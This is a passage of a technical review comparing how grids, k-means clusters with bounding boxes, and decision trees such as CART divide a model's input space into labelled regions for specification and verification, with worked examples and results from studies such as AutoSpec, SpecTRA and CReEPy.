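With four clusters, k-means divides each half between $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_1 = 1.0$, the widest gap left, so the B points at 0.4 stay with the A points. With six, the result depends on chance, because grouping 0 with 0.2, which separates the labels, gives the same sum of squares as grouping 0.2 with 0.4, which mixes them. The labels are sure to separate only with eight clusters, when each box has zero width along $x_1$.

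Rescaling the features to equal variance doesn't make the clusters match the labels here. It's generally good advice, because it stops a feature from dominating just because its numbers are large, but the split on $x_2$ still has the lower k-means objective, 16.0 against 21.7. No other rescaling of the two features would make two clusters match the labels either. If we shrink $x_2$ to less than about a quarter of its size, the best split moves to $x_1$, but it falls between 0.4 and 1.0.

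The algorithm can also get stuck at that split without rescaling if it has poor starting centres. The sum of squares is then 34.00, about fifteen times the best value, yet 12 points are labelled correctly instead of 8. So a lower sum of squares is not evidence of purer regions.

### What boxing adds

Jin and colleagues turn each cluster into a region by drawing its bounding box. They compute the region's output constraint from every data point inside the box, including points that k-means assigned to other clusters. If a cluster contains only ten B points but its box also includes twelve A points from a neighbouring cluster, the box gets the label A.

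This can happen even when the clusters are separate. Suppose the A points fill a disc of radius 2 around (0, 0) and the B points fill a disc of the same size around (3, 3). The discs don't touch, and k-means with two clusters separates them perfectly. But the box around the A points runs from −2 to 2 on both features and the box around the B points runs from 1 to 5, so the boxes share the square from 1 to 2 on both features. About 2.5% of each cluster's points lie in that square, and all of them count as errors because the two labels conflict there.

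The corners of a box become more of a problem as features are added. A round cluster fills 79% of its box with two features, 31% with four and only 0.25% with ten. With four or more features, most of the box is further from the centre than any point of the cluster, and part of it may well belong to other clusters.

### Why boxes miss new points

The sides of a box lie exactly at the most extreme points of its cluster, so a new point from the same distribution can easily fall just outside. How often this happens is simple to work out. Take one feature and a cluster of $m$ points, and add a new point. If the values are continuous, the new one is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the sorted order. It falls outside the box only if it comes first or last, so it falls inside with probability $(m-1)/(m+1)$. With $d$ independent features, it must fall inside on every one:

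$$P(\text{inside}) = \left(\frac{m-1}{m+1}\right)^{d} \approx e^{-2d/m} .$$

Bounding boxes therefore also work less well as the number of features grows, but the problem is much milder than for the grid. To cover 90% of new points, a cluster needs about 19 points per feature, or roughly 1,500 points for 78 features.

Jin and colleagues published counts that allow a rough check. They used twice as many points to draw the boxes as to test them, which lets us work out the average cluster size. The last of the three tasks is to identify a radio transmitter's beam from 4,096 signal measurements.

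| Task | Features | Mean points per cluster | Coverage by the formula | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network speed | 4 | 15,800 | 99.95% | 99.89% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | 1,600 | 91% | 99.1% |
| Radio beams | 4,096 | 30 | practically 0% | 24% |

The formula predicts coverage fairly accurately with four features but gives far too low a figure with many. The main reason is probably that the features depend on each other, so a point with a typical value on one feature tends to have typical values on others. A new point that misses its own cluster's box can also fall in a neighbouring cluster's box and still be covered. The measured coverage is what the formula would give for about 7 independent features in intrusion detection and about 21 in the radio task. Even so, 34,261 of the 45,000 radio test points fell in no box.

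The formula also shows why one can't raise $k$ until the labels separate. More clusters mean fewer points in each, which lowers coverage. With 1.6 million points and 78 independent features, 1,000 clusters would cover 91% of new points, 10,000 would cover 38%, and 100,000 would cover less than 0.01%. Widening each box by a margin restores some coverage but makes the boxes overlap more.

### When clusters and labels agree

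K-means works well when the label changes where there are few data points. In the 16-point example, two clusters would get every point right if the label depended on $x_2$ and changed at 1.5, and four clusters would if it changed at $x_1 = 0.7$. K-means has trouble with the actual boundary at $x_1 = 0.3$ because the points on either side of it are 0.2 apart, the same distance as between the two columns of A points, so nothing in the inputs marks the boundary.

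Whether real labels behave this way depends on where they come from. Different species of flower or kinds of network attack may form separate groups, but the threshold in a bank's minimum-income rule may fall in the most crowded part of the data.

Map-making provides good evidence that regions drawn without labels can mix labels less than squares do. Alonso, Jokar Arsanjani and Masegosa (2026), in *Adaptive Land Units from Earth Embeddings*, divided Denmark into units of land by merging neighbouring map pixels with similar satellite data. They measured impurity, the share of pixels whose land use differs from the most common one in their unit. On ten test areas, the merged units had an impurity of 0.132, against 0.196 for squares, at almost the same density (32.4 and 31.6 units per square kilometre). Squares had to be 4.8 times as numerous to match the merged units' impurity. Even squares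 that were smaller where the land varied more had to be 4.5 times as numerous, so the gain came mostly from the shape of the borders.

This case is favourable because a field or a forest looks much the same throughout and different from its neighbour, so the data change where the label does. The result also depended on how each pixel was described. When Alonso and colleagues clustered the raw satellite image instead of numbers that a neural network had computed from it, they needed about twice as many units for the same purity. Their method was a form of hierarchical clustering, not k-means, and it partitions a map rather than a model's input space. The units can also take any outline on the map. The advantage comes from these outlines, so boxes would lose at least part of it.

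### Splitting clusters until each has one label

The most direct repair is to keep k-means and check its clusters against the labels.

1. Run k-means with as many clusters as there are labels.
2. Accept every cluster whose points all have the same label.
3. Run k-means again inside each remaining cluster, with as many clusters as it has labels.
4. Repeat until no mixed cluster is left.

Gopinath and colleagues took this approach in DeepSafe, a method for finding regions where a neural network should give every input the same label.

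On the 16 points, the first round separates the upper and lower halves, both of which have mixed labels. The second splits off the points at $x_1 = 1.0$, which are all B. The third divides the points at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, where the same tie occurs as before. The procedure ends with six regions if the tie is broken favourably and eight if it isn't, though two would be enough. Splits that don't help separate the labels, like the one on $x_2$, stay in the list permanently and make every later cluster smaller.

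Label noise makes this worse, because the procedure keeps splitting until it has isolated the mislabelled points. If 1% of 1.6 million recorded labels are wrong, that means isolating 16,000 points whose neighbours mostly have another label. Splitting can stop earlier, for example once a cluster is 95% pure or falls below a minimum size. A deterministic model's outputs have no such noise, but it still takes many clusters to follow a slanting boundary.

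Pure clusters also don't guarantee pure boxes, as the two discs showed. A safer version of step 2 checks all the points in the box instead of only those in the cluster, but it will usually produce more regions.

### Dividing the outputs first

Another option is to separate the data by output before clustering. Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018) do this for models with numerical outputs in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*. They divide the output range into $H$ intervals and run k-means with $W$ clusters on the inputs whose outputs fall in each interval, which gives $H \times W$ regions. They then fit a linear formula to the outputs in each region, whereas Jin and colleagues would give an interval of values.

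One of their experiments shows that both stages matter. The model was a random forest trained on the true function $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, and the budget was four regions.

| Output intervals | Clusters in each | Mean squared difference from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.18 |

The top row is k-means alone. Cutting only the outputs also fails, but because the same output can occur in separate parts of the input space. The function equals 4 wherever $x_1 + x_2$ is 2 or −2, and no single linear formula suits both places. Clustering the inputs separates them. But the best combination of intervals and clusters varies with the data. On Boston house prices, four intervals with one cluster each gave an error of 3.40, two intervals with two clusters each gave 6.40, and k-means alone gave 8.80.

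Ahuja and colleagues choose the cuts in the output range by dynamic programming, which builds the best set of intervals from the best solutions for fewer points and intervals. They estimated that this would take three days for 20,640 districts in California, while an approximate version took 700 seconds. Giving each interval the same number of points was nearly as good on this data, with an error of 0.084 against 0.076.

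This method makes the number of regions easy to control, but the regions do not translate well into specifications. A specification must work from the input to the output, but here we need the model's output to decide which region an input belongs to. If we put boxes around the clusters, the labels can mix again. In the example, the low outputs lie in a diagonal band where $x_1 + x_2$ is close to zero, and the smallest axis-aligned box around that band covers most of the input space, including many places where the output is high.

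When the outputs are classes, dividing them means clustering each label's points separately. On the 16 points, one cluster per label gives the two boxes scored in the first section, which are always right and cover 80% of new points. This works because neither label surrounds the other. If the A points formed a ring around the B points, the box for A would contain every B point, and avoiding that would require several clusters per label.

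### Grouping inputs by their permitted outputs

Chaudhary and colleagues separate the data by sets of outputs. Their algorithm, SpecTRA, starts from observations of hand-written reference programs.

1. Cut each feature into equal parts, and keep the cells that hold enough observations of every reference program.
2. List the outputs that occurred in each cell, and drop the cell if every possible output did.
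3. For each set of outputs up to a maximum size, gather all cells whose outputs belong to that set.
4. Group these cells with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense areas and leaves isolated ones out.
5. Draw the smallest box around each group, and permit every output that occurred in its cells.

Leaving out isolated cells is an advantage over k-means, which must assign every point to a cluster, so one stray point can stretch a box a long way. Step 1 is a very fine uniform grid. For congestion control, the task of deciding how fast to send data, the grid divides each of 12 features into 50 parts, giving about $2 \times 10^{20}$ cells. Since SpecTRA finishes in under 30 seconds, it presumably stores only the occupied cells.

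The number of output sets grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Six bitrates give a manageable 62 sets of one to five bitrates, but 20 possible outputs would give about a million. A minimum size keeps the list short: each group must contain at least 1% of the cells that remained after step 2. The result was 30 specifications for video streaming and one for congestion control.

The main drawback is that the constraints are loose. Of the 30 video specifications, one permits two of the six bitrates, ten permit three, and the other 19 permit four or five. Jin and colleagues require exactly one class, so they would discard all 30. The congestion control specification rules out only an unchanged sending rate, so the rate may rise or fall.

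Loose constraints are more useful when boxes overlap, as many of these do. One box, for buffers of 4.0 to 10.9 seconds, excludes the bitrate of 2,850 kilobits per second. A larger box, with the same download times and buffers up to 14.8 seconds, excludes 4,300. Both bitrates are ruled out for an input that falls in both boxes, so the two constraints together leave fewer possible bitrates than either does alone.

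The list describes some reference programs better than others. On held-out runs, the boxes covered 96% of the inputs for a program that chooses the bitrate based on the buffer's state, and the constraints held for nearly all of those inputs. For a more elaborate program that plans ahead, the boxes covered 59% of the inputs, and the constraints held for 87% of those.

### Clustering with the output included

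One can also add the output as another column and cluster everything together, instead of separating the data by output. For the 16 points, suppose both features are rescaled to equal variance and a third coordinate is added that is 0 for A and $w$ for B. The label split then has the lowest sum of squares once $w$ exceeds about 1.2. If the label column has the same variance as the features, $w$ is 2, so two clusters get all 16 points right.

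With 78 features, the label would be only one of 79 columns and might make little difference, so someone has to choose a larger weight for it. A very large weight makes the method equivalent to dividing the outputs first. The final boxes can still overlap because they bound only the inputs.

*Unveiling Opaque Predictors via Explainable Clustering* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2023) presents CReEPy, a method of this family. CReEPy replaces the output column of the training data with the model's predictions, passes the data to a clustering algorithm that produces boxes, and writes the boxes as rules. One algorithm it can use is CREAM, which Sabbatini and Calegari describe in *Explainable Clustering with CREAM* as follows:

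1. Draw the smallest box around all the data.
2. Find clusters inside it with a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as draws from several bell-shaped distributions and, unlike k-means, allows elongated clusters.
3. Remove outliers from each cluster with DBSCAN, and draw a box around what remains.
4. For each of these boxes, consider dividing the data into the points that formed the box and all the others. Compute the average error of the two parts when each gets its own output.
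5. Keep the division with the lowest error.
6. Repeat inside each part whose error is still above a threshold, up to a maximum depth.

The procedure uses the outputs to choose which box to keep and when to stop, so it usually discards a cluster that doesn't help to predict them. This avoids much of the unnecessary work of splitting every mixed cluster. But step 5 chooses only among the boxes that the earlier steps propose, and if none of them follows the change of label, the division will be poor. Repeating the procedure gives more chances to find a box that does.

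A maximum depth of $\delta$ allows at most $2^\delta$ regions, and the published rule lists are short. CReEPy produced three rules for a classifier of iris flowers, one per species, and two to four rules for each of six regression models. The rules for the regression models use linear formulas because constant outputs predicted much worse. None of the data sets had more than five features.

The rules are short partly because they are applied in order. In one version of the iris list, a flower is *virginica* if its petal is 4.75 to 6.90 cm long and 1.55 to 2.60 cm wide. Otherwise, it is *versicolor* if the petal is 2.90 to 6.90 cm long and 0.90 to 2.60 cm wide. If neither rule applies, it is *setosa*. When a flower fits more than one rule, the first match decides its label. The ordering also leaves no gaps within the outermost box, so a new point is uncovered only if it lies outside the range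 of all the data.

But the region for *versicolor* is a box with another box cut out of its corner, so a reader who takes the second rule on its own will misread it. A verifier that accepts only plain boxes would need two for this L-shaped region. In general, cutting one box out of another with $d$ features can leave a shape that takes $2d$ boxes to describe, so a single rule over 78 features could become 156 specifications.

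## What does a tree that uses the labels gain, and where does it fail?

A decision tree uses the labels to determine where to cut. Jin and colleagues use CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the data in one region and works as follows.

1. For each feature, list the possible thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring values.
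2. For each threshold, compute how mixed the labels on either side would be.
3. Cut the region at the threshold that leaves the labels least mixed.
4. Repeat in both new regions until a stopping rule applies.

One threshold per gap is enough, because every threshold in the same gap divides the data the same way. The search is greedy, so CART makes the best cut available at each step, regardless of which cuts could follow. Finding the best tree overall is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, as Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*.

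For classes, the usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. If a share $p_k$ of a region's points carries label $k$, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 .$$

Impurity is 0 for a pure region and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels. The impurity after a cut is the average of the impurities on the two sides, weighted by the number of points on each side. The 16 points start at 0.5, and the candidate cuts score as follows.

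| Cut | One side | Other side | Impurity after | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0.1$ | 4 A | 4 A, 8 B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| $x_1 = 0.3$ | 8 A | 8 B | 0 | 0.50 |
| $x_1 = 0.7$ | 8 A, 4 B | 4 B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| $x_2 = 0.05$, 1.5 or 2.95 | half A, half B | half A, half B | 0.50 | 0 |

For example, the larger side of the cut at 0.1 has an impurity of $1 - (4/12)^2 - (8/12)^2 = 0.44$. It holds 12 of the 16 points and the other side is pure, so the weighted average is $0.75 \times 0.44 = 0.33$. CART cuts at 0.3 and stops with two pure leaves, which classify all 16 points correctly. K-means with two clusters got 8 right, and the 2 by 2 grid got 12.

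For quantities, CART uses the variance of the values instead. A cut that sends $N_L$ of a region's $N$ points to the left and $N_R$ to the right reduces the variance by

$$\frac{N_L N_R}{N^2}\,(\bar y_L - \bar y_R)^2 ,$$

where $\bar y_L$ and $\bar y_R$ are the average values on the two sides. A good cut therefore separates high values from low ones and leaves plenty of points on both sides. For two classes coded as 0 and 1, the variance is exactly half the Gini impurity, as *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) notes, so both measures choose the same cut.

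The path from the top of the tree to a leaf defines the leaf's box. Each cut along the path adds a bound or tightens an earlier one. The path "$x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.3$, $x_1 > 0.2$, $x_2 \le 0.7$" ends in a box from 0.2 to 0.5 on $x_1$ and from 0.3 to 0.7 on $x_2$. Features with no cut on the path have no bounds, so a leaf six cuts deep has at most six bounds, even with 78 features. A grid cell or a bounding box would have 156.

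The method is also fast. Jin and colleagues put its average running time at $O(Nd \log N)$, which is roughly 2.6 billion operations for the intrusion detection data. One round of k-means with 1,000 clusters takes about fifty times as many.

### When to stop cutting

Without a stopping rule, CART cuts until every leaf is pure or can't be divided. Users can limit the tree's depth or number of leaves, or set a minimum number of points per leaf. They can also require each cut to reduce impurity by a minimum amount, where the reduction is weighted by the region's share of the data.

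In *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART*, Xu, Cai and Tan (2026) compare the last two rules for numerical outputs. They prove that, under some assumptions about the function, a suitable minimum decrease gives nearly the best possible error at every point, whether the output changes quickly or slowly there. They also prove that a minimum leaf size cannot do this, even with one feature.

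A minimum leaf size of $m$ makes the tree cut until every leaf holds between $m$ and $2m - 1$ points. Suppose a million points are spread along one feature. Where the output rises steadily, the error formula from the section on grids gives a best leaf width of about 0.01, or 10,000 points. Where the output is constant, a leaf should cover the whole flat stretch, which might hold 300,000 points. No single $m$ suits both places, but requiring each cut to reduce the error by a minimum amount does, because cutting a flat stretch doesn't reduce the error.

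One can also let the tree grow too large and then prune it by merging leaves that contribute too little. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* describes the usual method, which adds a fixed penalty per leaf to the tree's error and selects the pruned tree with the lowest total.

### What the labels gain

Cutting a feature that doesn't affect the label doesn't help a tree separate the labels, except by chance. On the 16 points, every cut on $x_2$ has a decrease of zero. If we added 76 features of random numbers, the chance that any of them separated the labels as well as $x_1$ would be about 1%. With noisier labels, the relevant features have a smaller advantage and such accidents are more common, so a tree may sometimes cut an irrelevant feature.

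Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, work out how much data this selection takes. They assume $d$ independent features with two equally likely values each, of which only $s$ matter. If the function meets a condition explained below, CART needs a number of points proportional to $2^s \log d$. The factor $2^s$ is the number of cells in a grid on the relevant features alone, and the data needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. Going from 78 features to 4,096 roughly doubles the data needed, but multiplies the number of cells in a grid with two intervals per feature by $2^{4018}$.

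Tan and colleagues admit that their assumptions are unlikely to describe any real data set, but similar results exist for continuous features. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* proves that CART's error goes to zero even if the number of features grows exponentially with the amount of data, provided the function is a sum of one-feature effects with limited total variation. However, the upper bound on the error shrinks very slowly. Its main term is proportional to $1/(\log_2 n + 6)$ for $n$ data points, so increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million reduces that term by a factor of only 1.6.

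Xu and colleagues obtain much faster rates by assuming sufficient impurity decrease, which means that in every region some single cut removes at least a fixed share $\lambda$ of the remaining variance. If the output equals $x_1$, a cut in the middle removes 75% of the variance. If the output is the sum of four features, a cut through a cube removes only 19%, because it reduces the variance from just one feature. Under this and some milder assumptions, the error depends on the number of relevant features. With 78 features of which 4 matter, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data, compared with $2^{80}$ times for the uniform grid. But *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) calls the assumption strong and says there is no clear general procedure for checking whether a given function meets it.

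A tree can also use the labels to make regions small only where the label changes over short distances. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, and the label is A up to 0.50, B from there to 0.51, A from there to 0.52, and B above that. A tree can describe this with three cuts and four leaves, whereas a uniform grid needs 100 intervals, nearly all of them in places where the label doesn't change.

### A pattern that no single cut reveals

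Now let the points be spread evenly over the square, and let the label be A if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on the same side of 0.5 and B if they are on opposite sides. The whole square is half A and half B, with an impurity of 0.5. Cutting either feature at 0.5 gives two halves, each with one quadrant of A and one of B, so the impurity stays at 0.5. No other threshold on either feature lowers it.

On this pattern, a tree that stops when no cut lowers the impurity has a single leaf and is right half the time. A 2 by 2 grid is right everywhere. So is a tree with four leaves, whose first cut does not lower the impurity but whose next two separate the labels perfectly. A tree can therefore represent the pattern, but the greedy search does not find it. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) calls such patterns pure interactions and explains that neither feature has an effect of its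 own that could guide CART to the pair.

In a finite sample, chance makes some cut look slightly useful. With two features, a tree without a stopping rule will eventually find the pattern, though with more leaves than necessary. With many irrelevant features it probably won't. Each cut roughly halves the data, so a path has about $\log_2 n$ cuts, and each is a blind draw from $d$ features until one of the right two comes up. Tan and colleagues prove that the probability of ever cutting $x_1$ or $x_2$ on the path to a given input is at most

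$$\frac{2(\log_2 n + 2)}{d-1} .$$

For 1.6 million points, this is 59% with 78 features and 1.1% with 4,096. The result holds for noiseless labels, so it also applies when the labels are a deterministic model's outputs. Other stopping or pruning rules don't help, and random forests, which average many trees, have the same limit. If one could find the tree with the smallest error, a number of points proportional to $\log d$ would again be enough.

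The merged-staircase property separates easy functions from hard ones. When the two values of each feature are coded as $-1$ and $1$, a function can be written as a sum of products of features. It has the property if the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new feature. The same-side pattern lacks it, because its only product, $x_1 x_2$, introduces two at once. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has it, and CART can find $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately and then detect the effect of $x_3$ within the resulting regions.

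Perfectly balanced quadrants are rare in practice. If one A quadrant holds 40% of the points and the other three hold 20% each, cutting $x_1$ at 0.5 lowers the impurity from 0.480 to 0.467. That may be enough for CART to choose $x_1$ over the irrelevant features, but a required minimum decrease of 0.02 would prevent the cut. Pruning is safer here because it evaluates the first cut together with the two that follow. A weak signal also takes a lot of data to detect. In $\alpha x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the term $\alpha x_1$ is the only sign that $x_1$ matters before the tree cuts $x_3$. Tan and colleagues show that CART needs at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ points to use it, or about 10,000 for $\alpha = 0.01$, ignoring constants.

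#### Looking further ahead

Zou and colleagues fix this by scoring each candidate first cut by the number of errors that remain once both sides have good subtrees. Trying every threshold would be slow, but moving a cut past $m$ data points can change the lowest achievable number of errors by at most $m$. If one cut leaves 500 errors and the best so far leaves 300, they can skip every threshold within 200 data points of the worse cut.

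For trees with two levels of cuts, the search is exact, so it would find the same-side pattern. For deeper trees, Zou and colleagues estimate the subtrees with CART to save time. The search could then miss a pattern that depends on three features at once, because CART is greedy and misses such patterns.

They tested the method on 59 data sets. On the eight with more than 10,000 points (the largest had about 60 million), it improved average test accuracy over CART by 3.66%. This useful but modest gain suggests that pure interactions don't dominate ordinary tabular data. Someone who suspects a pure interaction can also look for it directly with the grids on pairs of features described earlier.

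### Slanted boundaries

Suppose the label changes along the diagonal of a square, where $x_1 = x_2$. A tree can only approximate this boundary with a staircase. If it cuts the square into 25 equal strips along $x_1$ and then splits each strip once on $x_2$, it has 50 leaves and still mislabels 1% of the square. To halve the error, it must double the number of leaves. A boundary that depends on more features requires many more leaves. If the boundary lies where $x_4$ equals the average of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the same construction needs about 5,500 leaves for an error of 1%.

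An oblique tree can cut on a weighted sum of features, such as $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, and would need only one cut in either example. Ter Horst (2025) tested such trees in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis on scenario discovery. There, analysts run a simulation thousands of times with different inputs and look for the input regions that lead to a certain outcome. The task is very close to describing a model by regions.

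Ter Horst first compared six oblique algorithms on artificial shapes and selected HHCART(D). He then compared it with CART and two versions of PRIM, a method that looks for individual boxes, on two-dimensional shapes and on a model of the European Union's energy transition. HHCART(D) sometimes matched the accuracy of the established methods, but its regions were consistently more fragmented and harder to understand. On the energy model, its complicated weighted sums were effectively one-feature rules.

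This is decent evidence against using oblique trees by default, though it doesn't rule them out. All the algorithms were greedy, and none restricted a cut to a few important features, which ter Horst suggests trying next. Oblique leaves are also as hard to read as the tilted grid cells described earlier.

### Unstable trees and tiny leaves

A small change in the data can produce a very different tree. If two features separate the labels almost equally well, a few points may determine which one CART cuts on first, and every later cut depends on that choice. The resulting regions may therefore reflect the sample more than the model.

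When the labels are a model's outputs, querying the model more can reduce this problem. *Approximation Trees* (2018) generates new inputs, labels them with the model and continues until the choice of cuts settles. This can take many queries if the competing cuts are nearly equally good, since detecting a difference half as large generally takes four times the data. But when *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) repeated the procedure 100 times on breast cancer data, with trees at most three levels deep, the procedure failed to give a stable structure.

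Two trees that look different may describe the same behaviour. For the same-side pattern, one tree can cut $x_1$ first and another $x_2$, but both end with the same four boxes. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) warns that measuring the distance between trees by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other treats logically equivalent trees as different. For a list of regions, a better measure is how often two trees give the same input the same label.

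A tree can also be too deep. With 10 levels of cuts it has up to 1,024 leaves, which gives about 1,600 points per leaf for 1.6 million points. With 20 levels the average drops to 1.5, and leaves look pure because they hold so few points. If some recorded labels are wrong, a fully grown tree will isolate those points, just as repeated k-means did. At any depth, purity is too optimistic when it is measured on the same points used to choose the cuts.

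Some leaves are tiny even near the top of the tree. When a feature has little or no effect, CART tends to cut close to an end of its range, which is known as end-cut preference. On pure noise, the expected decrease in variance is the same at every threshold, but there are more chances of getting a large decrease by luck near the ends. This is because moving a cut from the 5th data point to the 15th can change the smaller side's average a lot, while moving a cut in the middle by ten points hardly changes the average on either side. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning and Its Implications* (2022) shows that the estimates in some parts of the input space can therefore improve extremely slowly as data accumulate.

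A tree can make end cuts even when the labels have no noise. In the same-side pattern, the labels along $x_1$ look random if $x_2$ is ignored, so the first cut is likely to take a thin slice off one edge. Requiring a minimum leaf size prevents the thinnest slices, though it has other drawbacks. *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees* (2025) instead minimises the larger of the two sides' errors, whereas CART minimises their total. In its simulations, this kept cuts close to the middle.

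### Leaves over empty space

A tree's leaves fill the whole input space, so its coverage is always 100%, but some of its statements may have no nearby data to support them.

*Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data* (2021) gives an example in which one leaf of a regression tree runs from 416.5 to 567.5 along a feature and the next runs from 567.5 to 711. There are no data between 469 and 666, which is two thirds of the combined length of the two leaves, and the cut at 567.5 is the midpoint of this gap.

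The tree's cut at 0.3 on the 16 points is also just the midpoint of a gap in the data. If a neural network changes from A to B at 0.35 instead, a verifier will report that it violates the specification, although no recorded label shows whether A or B is correct between 0.3 and 0.35.

If the labels are a model's outputs, we can query the model in the gap and adjust the tree's cut. With only recorded labels, we can't do this, so the list of regions should leave the gap out. The density-based method looks for a gap around each cut and for empty margins outside the observed points, and turns both into separate empty regions. On the 16 points, this gives the same two boxes as clustering each label separately. Like the k-means boxes, though, leaves trimmed to the observed range miss new points that fall just outside.

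#### A tree for density

Another way is to grow a second tree that separates dense space from empty space. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, imagine a second class of points spread evenly over the input space and use CART to separate them from the real points. The number of imaginary points needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but the algorithm doesn't have to generate any. A cut that divides a region's side in the ratio 1 to 9 divides its imaginary points in the same ratio, so the algorithm can calculate the impurity from the side lengths.

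Adding 16 imaginary points to the 16 real ones gives an impurity of 0.5. Cuts at $x_2 = 0.1$ and just below 2.9 isolate a band that contains no real points and 93% of the imaginary ones, which reduces the impurity to 0.06. Like k-means, the density tree finds this gap without using the labels. Ignoring the labels is harmless here because the density tree only determines where the list applies, while the label tree determines its contents.

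Gu and Easwaran show the danger of regions without training data, using a classifier that predicts whether a wall-following robot is turning sharply right. Its training data covered only a small part of the input space. The classifier was almost 100% accurate on those data but 66% accurate on test data that the training data did not represent, and it remained very confident far outside the training data. In further experiments, models made more errors on average in regions that the density tree had scored as poorly supported, so a user can reject inputs from these regions or collect more data there.

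### Separating other things than labels

CART needs only a measure of how much the points in a region differ, so a tree can separate points that differ in almost any quantity we can measure at each one. The labels can be the model's errors, for example. Other options use more than a single label.

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) describes agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action. For each observation, the method records the action, the value (the sum of later rewards, with distant ones counting less) and how the situation changes by the next step. It scores a cut by how much it decreases the impurity of each of these three quantities. Each decrease is divided by that quantity's impurity before any cuts, so that the scales are comparable, and the three results are added with weights that the user chooses. The tree also records how often the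 agent moves from one leaf to another, so it shows how the agent behaves over time as well as listing the regions.

They tested this on a simulated car on a straight road, with two features, position and speed, and two actions, accelerating left or right. They computed the best driving policy for each of four reward schemes, recorded 10,000 observations of each and grew trees of up to 200 leaves. A tree grown for only one quantity always predicted that quantity best. With equal weights, a tree predicted actions and changes almost as well once it had enough leaves, and the gap was largest at around 50 to 100 leaves. Its predictions of value were worse affected, because value varied within regions where the action stayed the same. One tree can therefore serve several purposes, but it needs more regions to do so.

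CART normally finishes one branch before starting the next, which wastes leaves when their number is limited. Bewley and Lawry instead always split the leaf with the highest product of impurity and number of points, so the available leaves go where they help most. The same approach would suit any description limited to a few regions.

Explanation methods such as SHAP often disagree about which features drive a model, because they treat interactions and correlated features differently. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement to grow a tree, looking for cuts that make the explanations agree.

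In their example, the model is $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and $x_1$ averages zero. A method that measures the effect of $x_1$ on its own gives zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that counts interactions in full gives $3x_1x_2$. Once the tree splits on $x_2$, both methods give $3x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = -1$.

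An ordinary regression tree's criterion would not favour that cut, because the average output is the same for both values of $x_2$ and for every value of $x_1$. The two features form a pure interaction, as in the same-side pattern. GRANITE can find the cut because its criterion measures the interaction itself. For $x_1$, one cut reduces the average squared disagreement between the two methods from 9 to 0. However, the resulting regions describe how the features influence the output, not what the output is, so one can't pass them to a verifier as specifications.

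## Which strategy did best when all were run on the same data?

Jin and colleagues ran all three strategies on four data sets. The tree scored highest on three of them and the grid on the fourth. These results depend a good deal on the researchers' choice of scores and settings, so the raw counts behind the scores are worth examining.

### The AutoSpec experiment

The smallest task is artificial. Its points belong to three classes arranged in spirals, and a method must predict a point's class from its two coordinates. The other three are the network-speed, intrusion-detection and radio tasks from the earlier sections. The network speeds come from recordings of mobile base stations, and intrusion detection has nine labels, such as "benign" or a type of password guessing.

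Jin and colleagues split each data set in the ratio 6:1:3, using the first part to draw the regions, the second to tune settings and the third to test. All three strategies used the same routine to attach output constraints, so in principle only the regions differed.

| Task | Features | Grid intervals per feature | Clusters | Maximum tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
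| Network speed | 4 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | 10 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Radio beams | 4,096 | 10 | 3,000 | 70 |

The number of clusters was chosen for each task from its validation results, while the grid always had ten intervals. Each grid run could take six hours on a 64-core processor. The main score is F1, given as a percentage.

| Task | Grid | K-means | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
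| Spiral | 96.85 | 90.36 | 99.63 |
| Network speed | 87.19 | 82.05 | 83.63 |
| Intrusion detection | no result | 93.71 | 99.98 |
| Radio beams | no result | 16.65 | 60.36 |

The two missing results are the time-outs from the section on grids, and they say nothing about the quality of a grid's regions.

F1 combines two kinds of failure, wrong statements and missing ones. The next table, which we calculated from the paper's counts, separates them by giving each outcome as a share of all test points.

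| Task | Method | Covered and right | Covered but wrong | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Grid | 93.9% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| | K-means | 82.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| | Tree | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Network speed | Grid | 77.3% | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| | K-means | 69.6% | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| | Tree | 71.9% | 28.1% | 0.02% |
| Intrusion detection | K-means | 88.2% | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| | Tree | 99.96% | 0.04% | 0% |
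| Radio beams | K-means | 9.1% | 14.8% | 76.1% |
| | Tree | 43.2% | 56.8% | 0% |

On the spiral, k-means came last, mainly because 12% of the test points fell outside its boxes. Its count of wrong statements was only slightly higher than the grid's.

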